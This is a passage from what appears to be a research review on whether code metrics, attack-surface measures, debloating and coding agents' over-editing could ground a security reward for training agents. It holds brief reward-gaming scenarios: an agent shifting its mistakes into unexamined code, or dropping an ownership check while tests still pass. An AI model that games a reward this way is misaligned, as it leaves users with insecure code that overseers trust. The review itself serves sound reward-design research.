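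A larger and more recent study by Weissberg, Pirch and colleagues (2025), *LLM-based Vulnerability Discovery through the Lens of Code Metrics*, looks at single functions, which are closer to what an agent writes in a patch. Their dataset has 224,533 C and C++ functions from 755 projects, and 6,062 of the functions are vulnerable. They trained a classifier on 23 metrics, including cyclomatic complexity, nesting and the number of memory operations, and tested it on later code. It reached an F1 score of 20.3%, against 4.4% for random guessing. F1 combines recall and precision, so a classifier would score 20% if it found a fifth of the vulnerable functions and a fifth of its flags were correct. Two static analysers that look for actual faults scored at most 14.2%.

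A classifier given only the number of local variables in a function (named values that the function uses internally) reached more than 90% of the score from using all 23 metrics. Eight of the metrics each reached more than 75% of that score on their own, and leaving out any one of the 23 made no significant difference. Weissberg and colleagues did not control for length, but the most likely explanation is that these metrics all measure, in slightly different ways, how much a function does.

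What a file does may predict vulnerabilities better than its size. Shin and colleagues compare their results with an earlier study of Mozilla's code, in which Neuhaus and colleagues predicted vulnerable components from the functions they called and the other files they included. The earlier model had a recall of 45% and a precision of 70%. Its training and test data came from the same period, which makes the task easier, but its precision was much higher than in Shin and colleagues' study. Attack surface measures also depend on what the code connects to, so they might have the same advantage over complexity measures.

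### Attack surface and past vulnerabilities

Manadhata and Wing tested their attack surface model on 48 vulnerability patches for Firefox and 21 for the file-transfer server ProFTPD. They reasoned that if a patch makes a program safer, it should often lower the program's attack surface measurement too.

| | Patches | Judged relevant | Lowered the measurement | Share of relevant patches | Share of all patches |
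|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firefox | 48 | 12 | 8 | 67% | 17% |
| ProFTPD | 21 | 10 | 7 | 70% | 33% |

The published 67% and 70% are shares of the relevant patches only. Of all 69 patches, 15 (22%) lowered the measurement. It was reasonable to set some patches aside, because a fix that adds a missing bounds check doesn't change the function's privilege or who can access it, and the model was never meant to measure such changes. But those patches matter for a reward. If most security fixes leave the attack surface unchanged, most of the corresponding mistakes would too, and a penalty on attack surface would not discourage them.

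The test also measures only how often the measurement falls when a patch is known to improve security. Rewarding an agent for lowering the measurement assumes the converse, that a lower measurement means security has improved. To support that assumption, one would also need to know how often ordinary patches lower the measurement.

In *Approximating Attack Surfaces with Stack Traces*, Theisen and colleagues used Windows 8 crash reports to avoid having to find entry points. A stack trace lists the functions that were in progress when a program crashed. If a user's action caused the crash, users can reach the listed functions, and perhaps an attacker can too. The team included every binary (a compiled program file) that appeared in these traces in the approximate attack surface.

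Binaries on the approximate attack surface made up 48.4% of the total and held 94.6% of the known vulnerabilities. On average, each had about 19 times as many known vulnerabilities as a binary off the surface. Counting only crashes in the kernel, the core of the operating system, narrowed the set to 7.1% of binaries, which held 40.6% of the vulnerabilities.

Some of that concentration may have other causes. Large, heavily used binaries have more chances to crash and more code that could be wrong, and the comparison did not control for size. People also discover some vulnerabilities through crashes, so a single crash could put a binary on both lists. Even so, reachability looks like a much stronger signal here than complexity did in the browser studies.

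Theisen and colleagues then tested whether the approximation would improve a conventional prediction model built from 29 metrics, including size, churn, complexity and earlier vulnerabilities. They ran the model on all the code, then only on code that appeared in the traces.

| | Recall, all code | Recall, code in traces | Precision, all code | Precision, code in traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binaries | 7% | 10% | 50% | 50% |
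| Source files | 2% | 5% | 50% | 69% |

The gain was small, and the recall on the right slightly overstates the model's performance because vulnerable code outside the traces no longer counts as a miss. The model would find five out of 100 vulnerable source files on the approximate surface.

The 48.4% figure suggests why. Restricting the search discards the half of Windows that has few vulnerabilities, which roughly doubles their concentration in what remains. The model still has to tell the flawed binaries in that remainder from the sound ones using the same metrics as before. A vulnerability almost always has to be reachable to matter, but most reachable code has no known vulnerability. This fits Howard's case for removing reachable code that nobody needs, but it doesn't make measuring reachability a way to find flaws.

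Crash traces wouldn't work as a reward because they accumulate as people use a program, and a route that an agent has just written has no crash history.

### Vulnerabilities that nobody has found

All of these studies count known vulnerabilities. A neutral file may be safe, or it may contain a flaw that nobody has noticed, so some of the 2,712 false alarms in the worked example could be correct. Shin and colleagues acknowledge the problem but argue that Firefox and Linux are so widely used that the known vulnerabilities are a fair sample. Their argument is less plausible for the small projects that many agents work on.

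*Large-Scale Empirical Study of Important Features Indicative of Discovered Vulnerabilities* (Zhang, de Carné de Carnavalet and colleagues, 2019) compared whole applications instead of files. It covered 780 open-source GitHub projects with a total of 6,498 reported vulnerabilities. The number of vulnerabilities had a correlation of 0.44 with the number of commits (recorded changes), 0.34 with the project's age, 0.27 with the number of functions and 0.20 with lines of code. Zhang and colleagues used the number of functions as a stand-in for attack surface, since a program can't have more entry and exit points than functions. This is a loose measure because it ignores which functions outsiders can reach.

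A project's age can distort the relationship between code size and reported vulnerabilities. The content management system opencms-core had 0.78 million lines of code, yet it had more reported vulnerabilities than SiberianCMS, which had 1.86 million. Opencms-core had been public for 2,331 days and SiberianCMS for 601, and Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to people having had longer to look for flaws. Attention can't explain everything, though. The numbers of people who had starred, watched or copied a project on GitHub are more direct signs of interest, but their correlations with reported vulnerabilities were only 0.08 to 0.14. Older projects may also contain code from before their developers took security seriously.

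The records are also incomplete. Lagerström and colleagues analyzed only 185 of the 1,063 publicly catalogued vulnerabilities listed in Chromium's bug tracker. Many of the missing ones were in outside projects that Chrome relies on, so their fixes did not appear in Chrome's own history. The Chrome correlations therefore leave out much of the harm that dependencies cause, which makes them close to useless for judging a penalty on dependencies.

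This matters more for a reward than for an inspection plan. A team that inspects the usual places will at least find the flaws that tend to occur there. An agent trained against a predictor built on these records would learn to avoid code that resembles what people have already examined, and might shift its mistakes into kinds of code they haven't.

### Predicting a vulnerability and causing one

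A metric can predict vulnerabilities even if what it measures doesn't cause them. The clearest example is the number of local variables, which was the best single predictor among the 23 metrics that Weissberg and colleagues tried. Nobody would expect a function to become safer because a programmer removed two intermediate variables and wrote the same calculation on one line.

In the Chrome models, files with fewer comments for their length were more likely to be vulnerable, perhaps because developers wrote them in a hurry. Adding comments to a file would lower its predicted risk without changing the program. Splitting a long file in two would also make each half look safer, even though every function would remain.

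Churn may be the hardest metric to interpret. Frequent changes could cause vulnerabilities, since each change can introduce a mistake. But developers may also change a file often because it does a difficult job, such as decoding images from untrusted websites, and changing the file less often would not make that job less risky. Lagerström and colleagues removed one source of confusion by leaving vulnerability fixes out of their churn count, but they say the overlap among their metrics still makes it difficult to identify causes.

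The causal argument for reducing attack surface doesn't depend on a correlation. If a program has no debug route, nobody can exploit a flaw in one. This is the main reason to take attack surface more seriously than complexity as something to reward. The argument doesn't show how much safer the program becomes, but experiments in removing code can address that more directly than any study of past vulnerabilities.

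These studies rank files or whole projects that do different jobs, whereas GRPO compares several patches for the same task. None of the studies tested whether the more complex of two implementations of the same invoice download is the more dangerous one. The correlations could be weaker within a task because the code's job no longer varies. They could even reverse, as with the ownership check in the invoice service.

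### Code written by agents

Almost everything above comes from code that people wrote. In *The Ground Is Shifting*, Bock, Mockus and Vasilescu (2026) ask how many classic findings about software still hold now that agents write code too. One of their examples is the finding that churn predicts faults. They suggest that heavy churn in an agent's code may reflect poor prompting rather than defects. They don't yet have an answer, and they call for researchers to repeat the old studies on projects with and without AI assistance.

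The best predictors may not carry over to code written by agents. In the kernel study, the number of developers who had worked on a file was the only single metric to meet the target in more than half of the runs. It presumably worked because developers who work on the same file sometimes make different assumptions. When one model writes most of a project, the count may stay at one even if code from separate sessions relies on assumptions that conflict just as badly.

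The number of changes has also become harder to interpret. Many projects now squash-merge, combining all the commits in a proposed change into one when they accept it, so three weeks of revisions can look like a single change. Bock and colleagues found at least one such merge in 39% of large public projects in 2025, up from 18% in 2016. An agent can also inflate the count by rewriting a function several times in an hour. When GPT-5.4 added 60 lines to fix a one-line bug, the resulting churn had none of the causes that make human churn informative.

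Complexity and length are easy to compute for an agent's code, but they were already the weaker predictors. Length might also be less closely linked to risk in an agent's code than in a person's. A person who writes a long function is often struggling with a hard problem, while an agent might write long functions full of routine checks. The link could instead be stronger for agents if they lose track of their own assumptions in long functions. Nobody has measured which happens.

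Testing how well these metrics predict real vulnerabilities would require a large collection of agent-written code with labeled vulnerabilities, and existing data are inadequate. *The Data Problem in Software Vulnerability Analysis* (2026) reports that one team had to label 500 agent steps by hand to detect risky behavior because no labeled collection existed. Even for human code, results have been hard to reproduce. Only 25.5% of the deep-learning vulnerability detectors in one review had a released tool, and most of those that could be reproduced failed to fully process a different real-world dataset.

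Reachability should carry over best to agent-written code. An attacker can call an open debug route whether a person or an agent wrote it, and the route runs with the same privileges either way. The code behind such a route may be flawed more or less often when an agent writes it, which would change how large the penalty for adding the route should be.

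## Does removing code make software safer?

Long, busy files tend to contain more vulnerabilities, but that doesn't show whether shortening them makes software safer. Research on debloating, which is the removal of code or features that a program's users don't need, provides more direct evidence. Researchers can check which known vulnerabilities were removed along with the code and what stopped working.

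*A Broad Comparative Evaluation of Software Debloating Tools* (2023) distinguishes two types of unneeded code. Some is useless to everyone, such as library functions that a program loads but never calls. The rest is useful to some users and not others, so whoever removes it must first decide what the program's users need. Most debloating tools treat code as needed if it runs during normal use or if a set of tests requires it. An agent rewarded for passing tests with as little code as possible would follow much the same rule.

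### Cutting a program down to its tests

*Effective Program Debloating via Reinforcement Learning* (Heo, Lee and colleagues, 2018) presents CHISEL, a tool that takes a program's source code and a pass/fail script, then searches for a smaller program that still passes. The script compiles the program and checks that the wanted features still give the right results and that the unwanted ones don't crash.

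The search builds on delta debugging, a trial-and-error method. It deletes part of the program, runs the script, and keeps the deletion if the script passes. Otherwise, it restores the code and tries deleting something else. It stops when the program is "1-minimal", meaning that deleting any single remaining element would make the script fail. In the worst case, the number of trials grows with the square of the program's size, and each trial involves compiling and testing.

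Most trials fail because the deleted part contains something that the rest of the program needs. CHISEL uses reinforcement learning to reduce these failures. It records which statements each version contained and whether that version passed, fits a decision tree to the records, and next tries the version that the tree rates most likely to pass. On `mkdir`, a program that creates folders, this cut the number of trials from 5,169 to 1,174. The learning only speeds up the search, and whether a program is acceptable still depends only on the script.

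Heo and colleagues tested CHISEL on ten Unix utilities of 13,000 to 90,000 lines, each with a known vulnerability. They kept only the options that BusyBox, a package of small hand-written equivalents, supports. For the archiving program `tar`, that meant 8 of 97. A static analysis first removed code that could never run. CHISEL then cut the remaining 55,848 statements by 89%, to 6,111. The BusyBox versions had 4,729.

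By Heo and colleagues' count, CHISEL removed six of the ten vulnerabilities, four from unwanted features and two from wanted ones. Deletion can't easily fix the other four, which included race conditions. The flaw in `tar` was in code meant to make file names safe before extraction. CHISEL deleted both that code and the code that overwrites existing files. Deleting only the faulty safety code could have made `tar` more dangerous.

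### What the tests missed

According to the University of Pennsylvania's project page for CHISEL, the reduced program is guaranteed to be correct with respect to its specification "and is therefore robust". That conclusion holds only if the test script covers everything that matters. In the search program `grep`, CHISEL deleted lines that enlarge a block of memory when it fills up, because no test had filled it. Heo and colleagues found the problem by fuzzing, which means running a program on many generated inputs to see whether it crashes. They added the crashing inputs to the script and ran CHISEL again, repeating the process for usually no more than three rounds. They acknowledge that it may miss some faults.

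Qian, Hu and colleagues (2019), in *RAZOR*, reran CHISEL's reduced programs on the test cases. Seven of the ten programs failed at least one test, and together they failed about a tenth of the 272 tests. The compression program `bzip2` decompressed its input whichever option the user chose. `grep` found matching lines but didn't print them, which CHISEL's test script had missed because it discarded all output. `gzip` entered an endless loop, and the script had counted the timeout as a pass.

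Qian and colleagues also checked 16 vulnerabilities from the programs' histories, including some that developers had already fixed. They compared CHISEL with their own tool, RAZOR, which removes less code.

| Version of the ten programs | Vulnerabilities removed | Fixed vulnerabilities brought back | Vulnerabilities present |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | n/a | n/a | 10 |
| CHISEL | 6 | 3 | 7 |
| RAZOR | 4 | 0 | 6 |

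CHISEL brought back two vulnerabilities in `bzip2` and one in `grep` by deleting the code that had fixed them. A security fix often adds a check for an unusual input, and CHISEL can delete that check if no test supplies the input. A difference of one vulnerability between the tools is too small to rank them, but CHISEL removed more code with no overall gain on this measure.

RAZOR keeps the code that runs on sample inputs, plus code that probably belongs to the same features, such as an alternative branch that calls no new functions. Without this extra code, `grep` failed on all 38 new inputs, even though they used the same features as the samples. When RAZOR kept the most extra code, all ten programs handled their new inputs without crashing, and the average reduction in code fell from 78.7% to about 66%. *Improving Program Debloating with 1 DU Chain Minimality* (2024) presents a later tool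 that removes more known vulnerabilities than either CHISEL or RAZOR and avoids reintroducing fixed ones.

The invoice service's tests have the same gap, because they never request another customer's invoice. CHISEL, run on patch A with those tests, would keep the sign-in check and delete the ownership check. Fuzzing for crashes wouldn't reveal the missing check, because a service that returns the wrong invoice doesn't crash. A coding agent has learned from a great deal of human code, so it may include the ownership check even when rewarded for small code. But if it left the check out, the tests would still pass.

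### Removing whole features

A tool can avoid deleting individual checks by removing only larger units, such as whole functions or files. In *Less is More*, Amin Azad, Laperdrix and Nikiforakis (2019) did this with four PHP web applications: phpMyAdmin, MediaWiki, WordPress and Magento. To find out which code people need, they ran 302 automated tests based on 46 online tutorials, along with a crawler, a vulnerability scanner and a program that clicked and typed at random. They then removed every file in which no code had run or, in a second version, every function that had not run.

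Amin Azad and colleagues traced 69 known vulnerabilities to specific lines of code. Removing files eliminated 13 of them, and removing functions eliminated 27. The results ranged from 12 of 20 in phpMyAdmin to 2 of 20 in WordPress, where most of the flaws were in core code such as the sign-in system. The researchers also tried eight working attacks on the reduced applications, and four failed. Outside packages were an especially large source of unused code. Of the 45 packages that came with one version of phpMyAdmin, 38 could be removed entirely.

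The reduced applications still passed the tutorial tests, but those tests had also determined which code to keep. Amin Azad and colleagues say they can't claim that real users would never need the removed code. In their system, a request for a missing function stops the application and records what happened, so if a function is wrongly removed, the user loses a feature but the program doesn't keep running in an unplanned state.

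*Attack Surface Metrics and Automated Compile-Time OS Kernel Tailoring* (Kurmus, Tartler et al., 2013) describes how to remove features from the Linux kernel without editing its source code. The kernel has more than 11,000 configuration options, and general-purpose distributions such as Ubuntu turn on as many as they can. The researchers recorded which kernel functions ran on a web server and on a workstation that shared files over a network. A program then matched those functions to options and produced a configuration that included them and little else.

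The web server's kernel shrank from 8,670 source files to 1,121. Kurmus and colleagues measured the attack surface by mapping which functions call which and counting the lines of code an attacker could reach. That code fell from 6.1 million lines to 0.9 million under their broadest assumptions about the attacker, and from 2.4 million to 0.4 million for an attacker with an ordinary account on the machine. The features removed from both machines included RDS, a rarely used type of network socket with a flaw that had let ordinary users take over a machine.

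The web server performed as well as before and gave essentially the same results under a security scan, even though the team had chosen the configuration before running the scan. The recording had missed eight necessary options, which the team added by hand. Unlike CHISEL, the process left the source code unchanged, so it could not delete a bounds check from a function it kept.

The share of code a tool removes is a poor guide to the share of vulnerabilities it removes, even among tools that cut larger units. The table also includes a later study, *Minimalist* (Jahanshahi, Amin Azad and colleagues, 2023), which analyzed the code of PHP applications without recording it as it ran.

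| Study | Software | Code removed | Known vulnerabilities removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amin Azad and colleagues, whole files | Four web applications | 33% | 19% of 69 |
| Amin Azad and colleagues, functions | Four web applications | 47% | 39% of 69 |
| Jahanshahi and colleagues | Four web applications | 18% | 38% of 45 |
| Kurmus and colleagues, web server | Linux kernel | 85% | 60% of 848 affected functions |
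| Kurmus and colleagues, workstation | Linux kernel | 82% | 49% of 848 affected functions |

Jahanshahi and colleagues removed less than half as much code as the function-level cut but about the same share of vulnerabilities, though the two studies used different sets of vulnerabilities. In the kernel for the web server, about 1% of the remaining functions had a past vulnerability, compared with about 0.3% of the removed functions. Kurmus and colleagues think this is partly because people examine heavily used code more closely, so rarely used code may have more undiscovered flaws than the recorded numbers would imply. Another possibility is that heavily used code does riskier work.

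Some of the removed lines were hardly part of the attack surface. Test files made up as much as 15% of one version of Magento. An attacker usually can't reach them unless someone has misconfigured the server, so deleting them reduces the line count much more than it improves security.

*A Broad Comparative Evaluation of Software Debloating Tools* is less encouraging. It reports that only 22% of attempts on programs of medium or high complexity produced a passable result. When the evaluation compared the original and reduced programs on generated inputs, it found that 13% of attempts produced a sound and robust program. By its metrics, the tools typically didn't improve security significantly. However, these were automated tools working on finished programs. A developer who never adds a debug route doesn't have to separate it from the rest of the code.

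### Counting reusable fragments

Some debloating studies also count gadgets, which are short pieces of a program's own code that an attacker can reuse after gaining some control over what the program runs. The idea is that fewer gadgets give the attacker less code to reuse. Heo and colleagues counted 66% fewer gadgets in CHISEL's reduced programs, while Qian and colleagues measured an 85.1% reduction for CHISEL on the same ten utilities. The figure evidently depends a lot on how researchers compile the programs and count the gadgets.

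In *Is Less Really More?* (2019), Brown and Pande object to measuring security by gadget count, because the count treats all gadgets as equally useful. Suppose a program has 1,000 gadgets, most of which duplicate each other, and debloating leaves 400. If one of the 400 is new and does something none of the original 1,000 could, the attacker has more options even though the count fell by 60%. Removing source code can create new gadgets because it changes how the compiler arranges the machine code.

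A better measure is what an attacker could do with the fragments that remain. Amin Azad and colleagues came closer to measuring this, using PHP's equivalent of gadgets. They looked for outside packages with published chains of fragments known to work in attacks, and found six cases across three of the applications. Removing unused functions broke the chains in all six, and removing unused files broke them in four. This test covers only published chains, but breaking one removes something an attacker could have used.

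### Restricting access to code that stays

Software can also become safer without losing any code. Manadhata and Wing cite the Sasser worm, which spread between Windows computers in 2004 through a flaw in the component that handles sign-ins. On Windows 2000 and Windows XP, an attacker could reach the faulty code over the network without an account. Windows Server 2003 had the same flaw, but only an administrator on the machine itself could reach it, so the worm did not spread there.

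The damage-effort ratio reflects this difference, but a count of lines or functions would not. Sasser is a single case chosen in hindsight, so it gives no estimate of how often restricting access stops an attack. It does show clearly how restricting access can stop one, since the two kinds of system had the same flaw but differed in who could reach it.

Reducing the attack surface can also leave a system less safe. Pendleton, Garcia-Lebron and Xu (2016), in *A Survey on Security Metrics*, warn that uninstalling security software shrinks the attack surface without necessarily improving security. An antivirus program reads files from untrusted sources and often runs with high privileges, so removing it shrinks the measured attack surface by a fair amount. But the machine also loses its protection against the malware that the program would have caught.

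Pendleton and colleagues also discuss a proposed alternative that counts only the parts of the attack surface that attackers have used before. They doubt that it would predict future attacks, since attackers may turn to parts they have so far ignored. Like crash traces, it would miss a newly written debug route.

### Features, access rights and lines of code

The best evidence supports removing whole features that nobody needs, along with their network services and outside packages. This evidence comes from web applications and an operating system, and it includes attacks that stopped working after the removal. Deleting a feature is also safer than turning it off. Amin Azad and colleagues describe a WordPress plugin, Total Donations, that attackers could exploit even after a site's owner had disabled it, because its code was still on the server.

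There is a strong causal argument for tightening access rights, but fewer measurements. None of these studies took a large set of vulnerabilities and counted how many would have been unreachable if the code had required a sign-in or administrator rights. That experiment looks feasible, since vulnerability reports often state what access an attacker needs.

The case for cutting lines is much weaker. Deleting patch B's debug route and deleting patch A's ownership check both shorten the code, and the invoice tests pass either way. Deleting the debug route is like taking RDS out of the kernel, but deleting the ownership check removes a protection, as CHISEL did when it removed security fixes from `bzip2` and `grep`.

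## How much do coding agents write beyond what a task needs?

A reward could push an agent to leave out unneeded code, which is easier than removing it later. How much the reward could achieve depends on how much unneeded code agents write today and whether any of it gives an attacker a new way in.

Researchers use the term "over-editing" for changing more code than a task requires. It is hard to measure on ordinary tasks because many patches can be correct and nobody knows the smallest one. Zhu and colleagues avoided this problem by creating the bugs themselves.

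### Small bugs with a known fix

The experiment used 400 Python functions, averaging about ten lines, that came with correct solutions and tests. Zhu and colleagues damaged each function in one or two places, for example by changing a comparison or the end point of a list slice, and kept it only if it failed its tests. The minimal repair is to undo the damage, which means changing a single token in half of the functions and never more than two lines.

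The excess edit distance of a repair is then:

excess = d(model's repair, damaged code) − d(minimal repair, damaged code)

Here d is the number of tokens one must insert, delete or replace to turn one version into the other, divided by the length of the longer version. Suppose a damaged function has 100 tokens, the minimal repair replaces one of them, and the model replaces 21. The excess is 0.21 − 0.01 = 0.20.

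Across 50 model settings (some models ran both with and without extended reasoning), successful repairs had a mean excess of 0.195, which means they changed about a fifth of the function more than necessary on average. Models differed widely. GPT-5.5 on a high reasoning setting repaired 82.3% of the functions with a mean excess of 0.299, more than four times that of Claude Opus 4.7. Extended reasoning had no consistent effect, and larger models didn't reliably make fewer unnecessary changes. In the Qwen2.5-Coder family, the excess rose from 0.108 with 14 billion parameters to 0.127 with 32 billion.

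Some of the excess is legitimate, because a model can fix a bug correctly in a different way. One annotator reviewed 100 high-excess repairs and found unnecessary edits in 82.3% of the cases clear enough to judge. The rest of those cases were valid alternative fixes.

Difficulty doesn't explain the rewriting either. Bugs in list slices produced the highest excess of any bug type, 0.353, but also the highest task success, 87.4%. Zhu and colleagues suspect that the model treats a one-token slice mistake as a sign that the whole function lacks proper checks, so it adds them.

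To see what the extra code did, they used GPT-5.5 to categorize the 530 successful repairs with an excess of at least 0.5 from five leading models. GPT-5.5 also defined the categories, and a repair could fall into several.

| Type of over-editing | Share of high-excess repairs | What the model did |
|---|---|---|
| Defensive generalization | 64.2% | Added broad validation, checks or fallbacks |
| Data-flow rewrite | 63.2% | Solved the task again instead of patching it |
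| Contract drift | 34.7% | Changed the function's outputs or side effects |
| Feature accretion | 23.6% | Added plotting or reporting |
| Dependency fallback | 3.2% | Added backup resources or hard-coded data |

Penalizing edit size on security grounds would discourage the most common type of addition, input validation, as much as it would discourage decorative plots. But a function that rejects malformed input is often safer than one that accepts it. Nobody in this experiment looked at which of the added checks would have stopped an attack.

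The basic request asked the model to fix and complete the function. Adding an instruction to "keep as much of the original code as possible" lowered the excess in all 50 settings, from a mean of 0.195 to 0.131. GPT-5.5's excess on the high setting fell from 0.299 to 0.159. Added cognitive complexity fell by 26.6%, while task success rose by 2.3 percentage points. The models were evidently able to make smaller repairs but mostly didn't without the instruction. Zhu and colleagues also trained models to make smaller edits.

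These tasks each need a fix of one or two tokens in an isolated function. An agent working on a repository usually gets a vaguer request and has far more places it could change.

### Why patch size misleads

On real tasks, the usual baseline is the patch the project's developer wrote. *Refine After Generation* (Luo, Keung et al., 2026) compared successful patches from 28 repair systems with the developers' patches for the same tasks. The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 issues from Python projects. All 28 systems changed more lines than the developers did. The median system changed 122% more lines, touched 13% more files and added 44% more cyclomatic complexity.

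These line counts include everything in the patch, so they don't necessarily show severe over-editing. The four systems with the most bloated patches were also the four that most often added tests or scripts for reproducing the bug. An agent that fixes a bug in three lines and then writes forty lines of tests would do badly in this comparison, though many reviewers would be pleased with the patch.

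In *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?*, Goel, Steenhoek and Hu (2026) examined whether the task needed each part of a patch. They collected 7,660 successful patches that 18 recent models wrote in GitHub's Copilot CLI coding agent. Of these, 6,728 were for SWE-bench Verified and 932 for DeepSWE, a set of 113 longer tasks in five programming languages.

They split each patch into blocks, where a block is a run of neighboring changed lines in one file and a new file counts as a single block. Then they reverted one block, left the others in place, and reran the task's tests. They counted the block as needed if any test failed and as unneeded if every test still passed.

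In the paper's example, a function should return nothing when given an empty date but raises an error instead. Suppose an agent's patch contains the fix, a check on the input's type, a renamed variable and a line that logs debugging information. Of these four blocks, only the fix makes a test fail when it is reverted, so one block in four is needed.

On SWE-bench Verified, the median model changed 2.33 times as many lines as the developers, much as Luo and colleagues had found. Without test files, the ratio was 1.09. For code alone, without documentation, comments or configuration, it was 0.86, so the median model changed slightly less code than the developers.

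Goel and colleagues count as extra edits all changes to tests, which the task's own tests can't judge, plus every unneeded block of any other type. What these consisted of depended on the tasks:

| Type of extra edit | SWE-bench Verified | DeepSWE |
|---|---|---|
| Tests | 61% | 26% |
| Code | 21% | 58% |
| Documentation | 13% | 12% |

DeepSWE tasks require new features, and the patches have about six times as many blocks. When an agent has more to build, code makes up a larger share of what it writes beyond the task's needs.

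The tests that agents added were useful. When Goel and colleagues planted 1,962 small bugs in the patched code, the agents' tests caught 68.1% of them, compared with 45.6% for the existing tests in the same files. The agents' tests also caught 102 bugs that the benchmark's own tests missed. A reward that subtracted points for every changed line would train an agent to stop writing tests like these.

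### How much of the code is unneeded

On SWE-bench Verified, an average of 11% of the code blocks in each patch were unneeded. Patches with only one code block, about half of the total, lower this average because their single block always counts as needed: reverting it undoes the whole fix. Across all patches, 3,987 of roughly 15,200 blocks, or 26%, were unneeded. Patches with at least two code blocks also averaged about a quarter unneeded.

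The method can miss surplus code as well as exaggerate it. GPT-5.4's 60 extra lines for a one-line bug were inside a single function. If they formed one block with the fix, reverting that block would break the tests, and the method would count all of it as needed. Likewise, if the agent working on the invoice service put patch B's debug route directly below the download function, the two would form one needed block. The method would identify the route as surplus only if it were in another part of the code.

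Most of the unneeded code changes how the program behaves. For 3,559 of the unneeded blocks, Goel and colleagues had a language model write short scripts that called the changed code, then ran the scripts with and without the block. The results differed in 89% of cases, for example because the block raised an error on some input or silently ignored one. They also ran the scripts on the developer's version to see which of the two results it matched.

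| Developer's version behaves like | Share of unneeded blocks |
|---|---|
| The agent's patch with the block | 35.5% |
| The agent's patch without the block | 44.6% |
| Sometimes one, sometimes the other | 3.7% |
| Neither | 4.7% |
| No difference between the versions | 11.5% |

The 35.5% in the top row mostly reflect gaps in the tests, since the developer wanted that behavior too but no test checked for it. The 44.6% are changes that nobody had asked for, as far as the developer's patch shows. They total 1,586 blocks, or about one for every four successful patches.

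### Agents compared with developers

Developers also write code that isn't needed to pass the same tests. On SWE-bench Verified, it made up 13.6% of the code blocks in an average developer patch, slightly more than the agents' 11.3%. Eleven of the 18 models left significantly less unneeded code than the developers, and three, all versions of Gemini Flash, left more. On DeepSWE, agents and developers were about even.

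The order changes with the definition of "needed". Goel and colleagues also applied a stricter check, which counts a block as needed even if it doesn't affect the test results, as long as it makes the program behave like the developer's version. The agents fall behind under that check. A third check counts a block as needed if removing it changes the program's behavior in any way.

| A code block counts as needed if | Agents | Developers | Difference |
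|---|---|---|---|
| The tests fail without it | 88.7% | 86.4% | +2.3 points |
| The tests fail without it, or it matches the developer's behavior | 92.5% | 97.0% | −4.5 points |
| The tests fail without it, or it changes behavior at all | 97.8% | 97.0% | +0.8 points |

The comparison in the middle row favors the developers. Any block in the developer's patch that changes behavior matches the developer's behavior by definition, so all of those blocks pass the check, but only some of the agents' do. That is why the developers score the same 97.0% in the last two rows. The row is still useful because it measures how often agents add behavior that the project's developer did not. It can't establish that developers are more disciplined, because nobody compared their patches with an outside standard.

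The tests affect the result just as much. On SWE-bench Pro, another benchmark, about half of the developers' code was enough to pass the tests. Professional programmers presumably don't write twice as much code as they should, so much of the other half must be necessary code that the tests don't check.

Models that solve more tasks don't necessarily write leaner patches. On SWE-bench Verified, the correlation between a model's task success and its share of needed code was close to zero (−0.10). On DeepSWE, which has long tasks, it was −0.59 across 17 models, so more successful models tended to write a larger share of unneeded code. Adjusting for which tasks each model had solved weakened the correlation only to −0.52. Luo and colleagues found a similar pattern in patch size. The 12 systems that solved the most tasks wrote patches 223% larger than the developers', compared with 118% for the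 bottom 12.

This would worry anyone training on tests alone, if whatever makes an agent better at long tasks also makes it write more. But 17 models from a few companies are a small sample, and some solve many tasks while writing relatively little unneeded code. Kimi K3 solved 66.4% of the DeepSWE tasks, and 82.2% of its code was needed. Gemini 3.7 Flash solved slightly more, 68.1%, but only 73.0% of its code was needed. The program that runs the model seems to matter much less than the model. When Goel and colleagues compared the same models in other coding agents, such as Claude Code and Codex CLI, the share of needed code changed by less than two percentage points.

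### Leftovers from the search, or part of the fix?

An agent often tries several edits before the tests pass. Mathai, Maniatis and colleagues (2026) argue in *TRIM* that agents' patches are too large because edits from abandoned attempts stay in them. In their main example, an agent fixing a memory leak in the Linux kernel changed 21 lines over three rounds of editing and testing. Three of those lines, all from the last round, fixed the leak and matched the developer's patch exactly.

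The tool TRIM uses the record of the agent's work to decide what to try removing. It first tries removing everything the agent wrote between one test run and the next, then all the remaining edits to a file, and finally single edits. It keeps a removal only if the tests still pass and the patch gets shorter. Like CHISEL, it can continue until no single remaining edit can be removed. On four agents' fixes for Linux kernel bugs, it removed between 17.9% and 32.9% of the changed lines.

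| Agent | Lines removed by dropping whole rounds | Lines removed in total |
|---|---|---|
| CrashFixer | 16.4% | 32.9% |
| SWE-agent | 5.6% | 17.9% |
| OpenHands | 13.3% | 26.6% |
| mini-SWE-agent | 17.4% | 26.0% |

Dropping whole rounds of edits accounted for between a third and two-thirds of the total. A round that can be removed without harm looks like an abandoned attempt, so the figures partly support the explanation.

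Goel and colleagues found nearly the opposite. They traced every block to the last step that changed it and had a language model label the purpose of that step. Only 154 of the 3,987 unneeded code blocks, or 3.9%, came from exploring, reproducing the bug or testing a hunch. Another 83% came from writing the fix, and 11% came from revising it.

Much of the disagreement is over definitions. Mathai and colleagues define surplus code as any edit that can be removed with the tests still passing, whatever its origin. They attribute it to the agent's search for a fix, but they don't label where each removed edit came from. Goel and colleagues count a block as debugging only if the last step to touch it was a debugging step. An agent's failed attempt at the real fix could therefore count as a leftover from the search in the first study and as part of the fix in the second. Under Goel and colleagues'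 definition, a debugging edit that the agent later adjusted while writing the fix would also count as part of the fix. Treating revision steps as debugging raises the 3.9% figure to 14.8%, which is still a small minority.

The studies also used different agents. Mathai and colleagues ran TRIM on SWE-bench Verified patches from Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model, and half of the lines TRIM removed were in scratch scripts that the agent had written to reproduce bugs. Goel and colleagues found that scratch scripts and debugging output rarely remained in the newer models' final patches. Those models also showed little trial and error. Only about a tenth of their code blocks came from revising a fix, and these were unneeded only slightly more often than blocks from the first attempt (29% against 25%).

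Stopping the agent as soon as all of its own tests passed would have removed little of the surplus code. Goel and colleagues rewound 3,031 patches to that point, and the number of code blocks fell by just 2%, from 7,419 to 7,269.

The evidence favors the explanation that current models write the extra code as part of the fix itself, rather than leaving it behind after debugging. If so, telling an agent to clean up after debugging would remove very little, and a reward would have to change the code the model writes as its solution.

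### Removing the surplus afterwards

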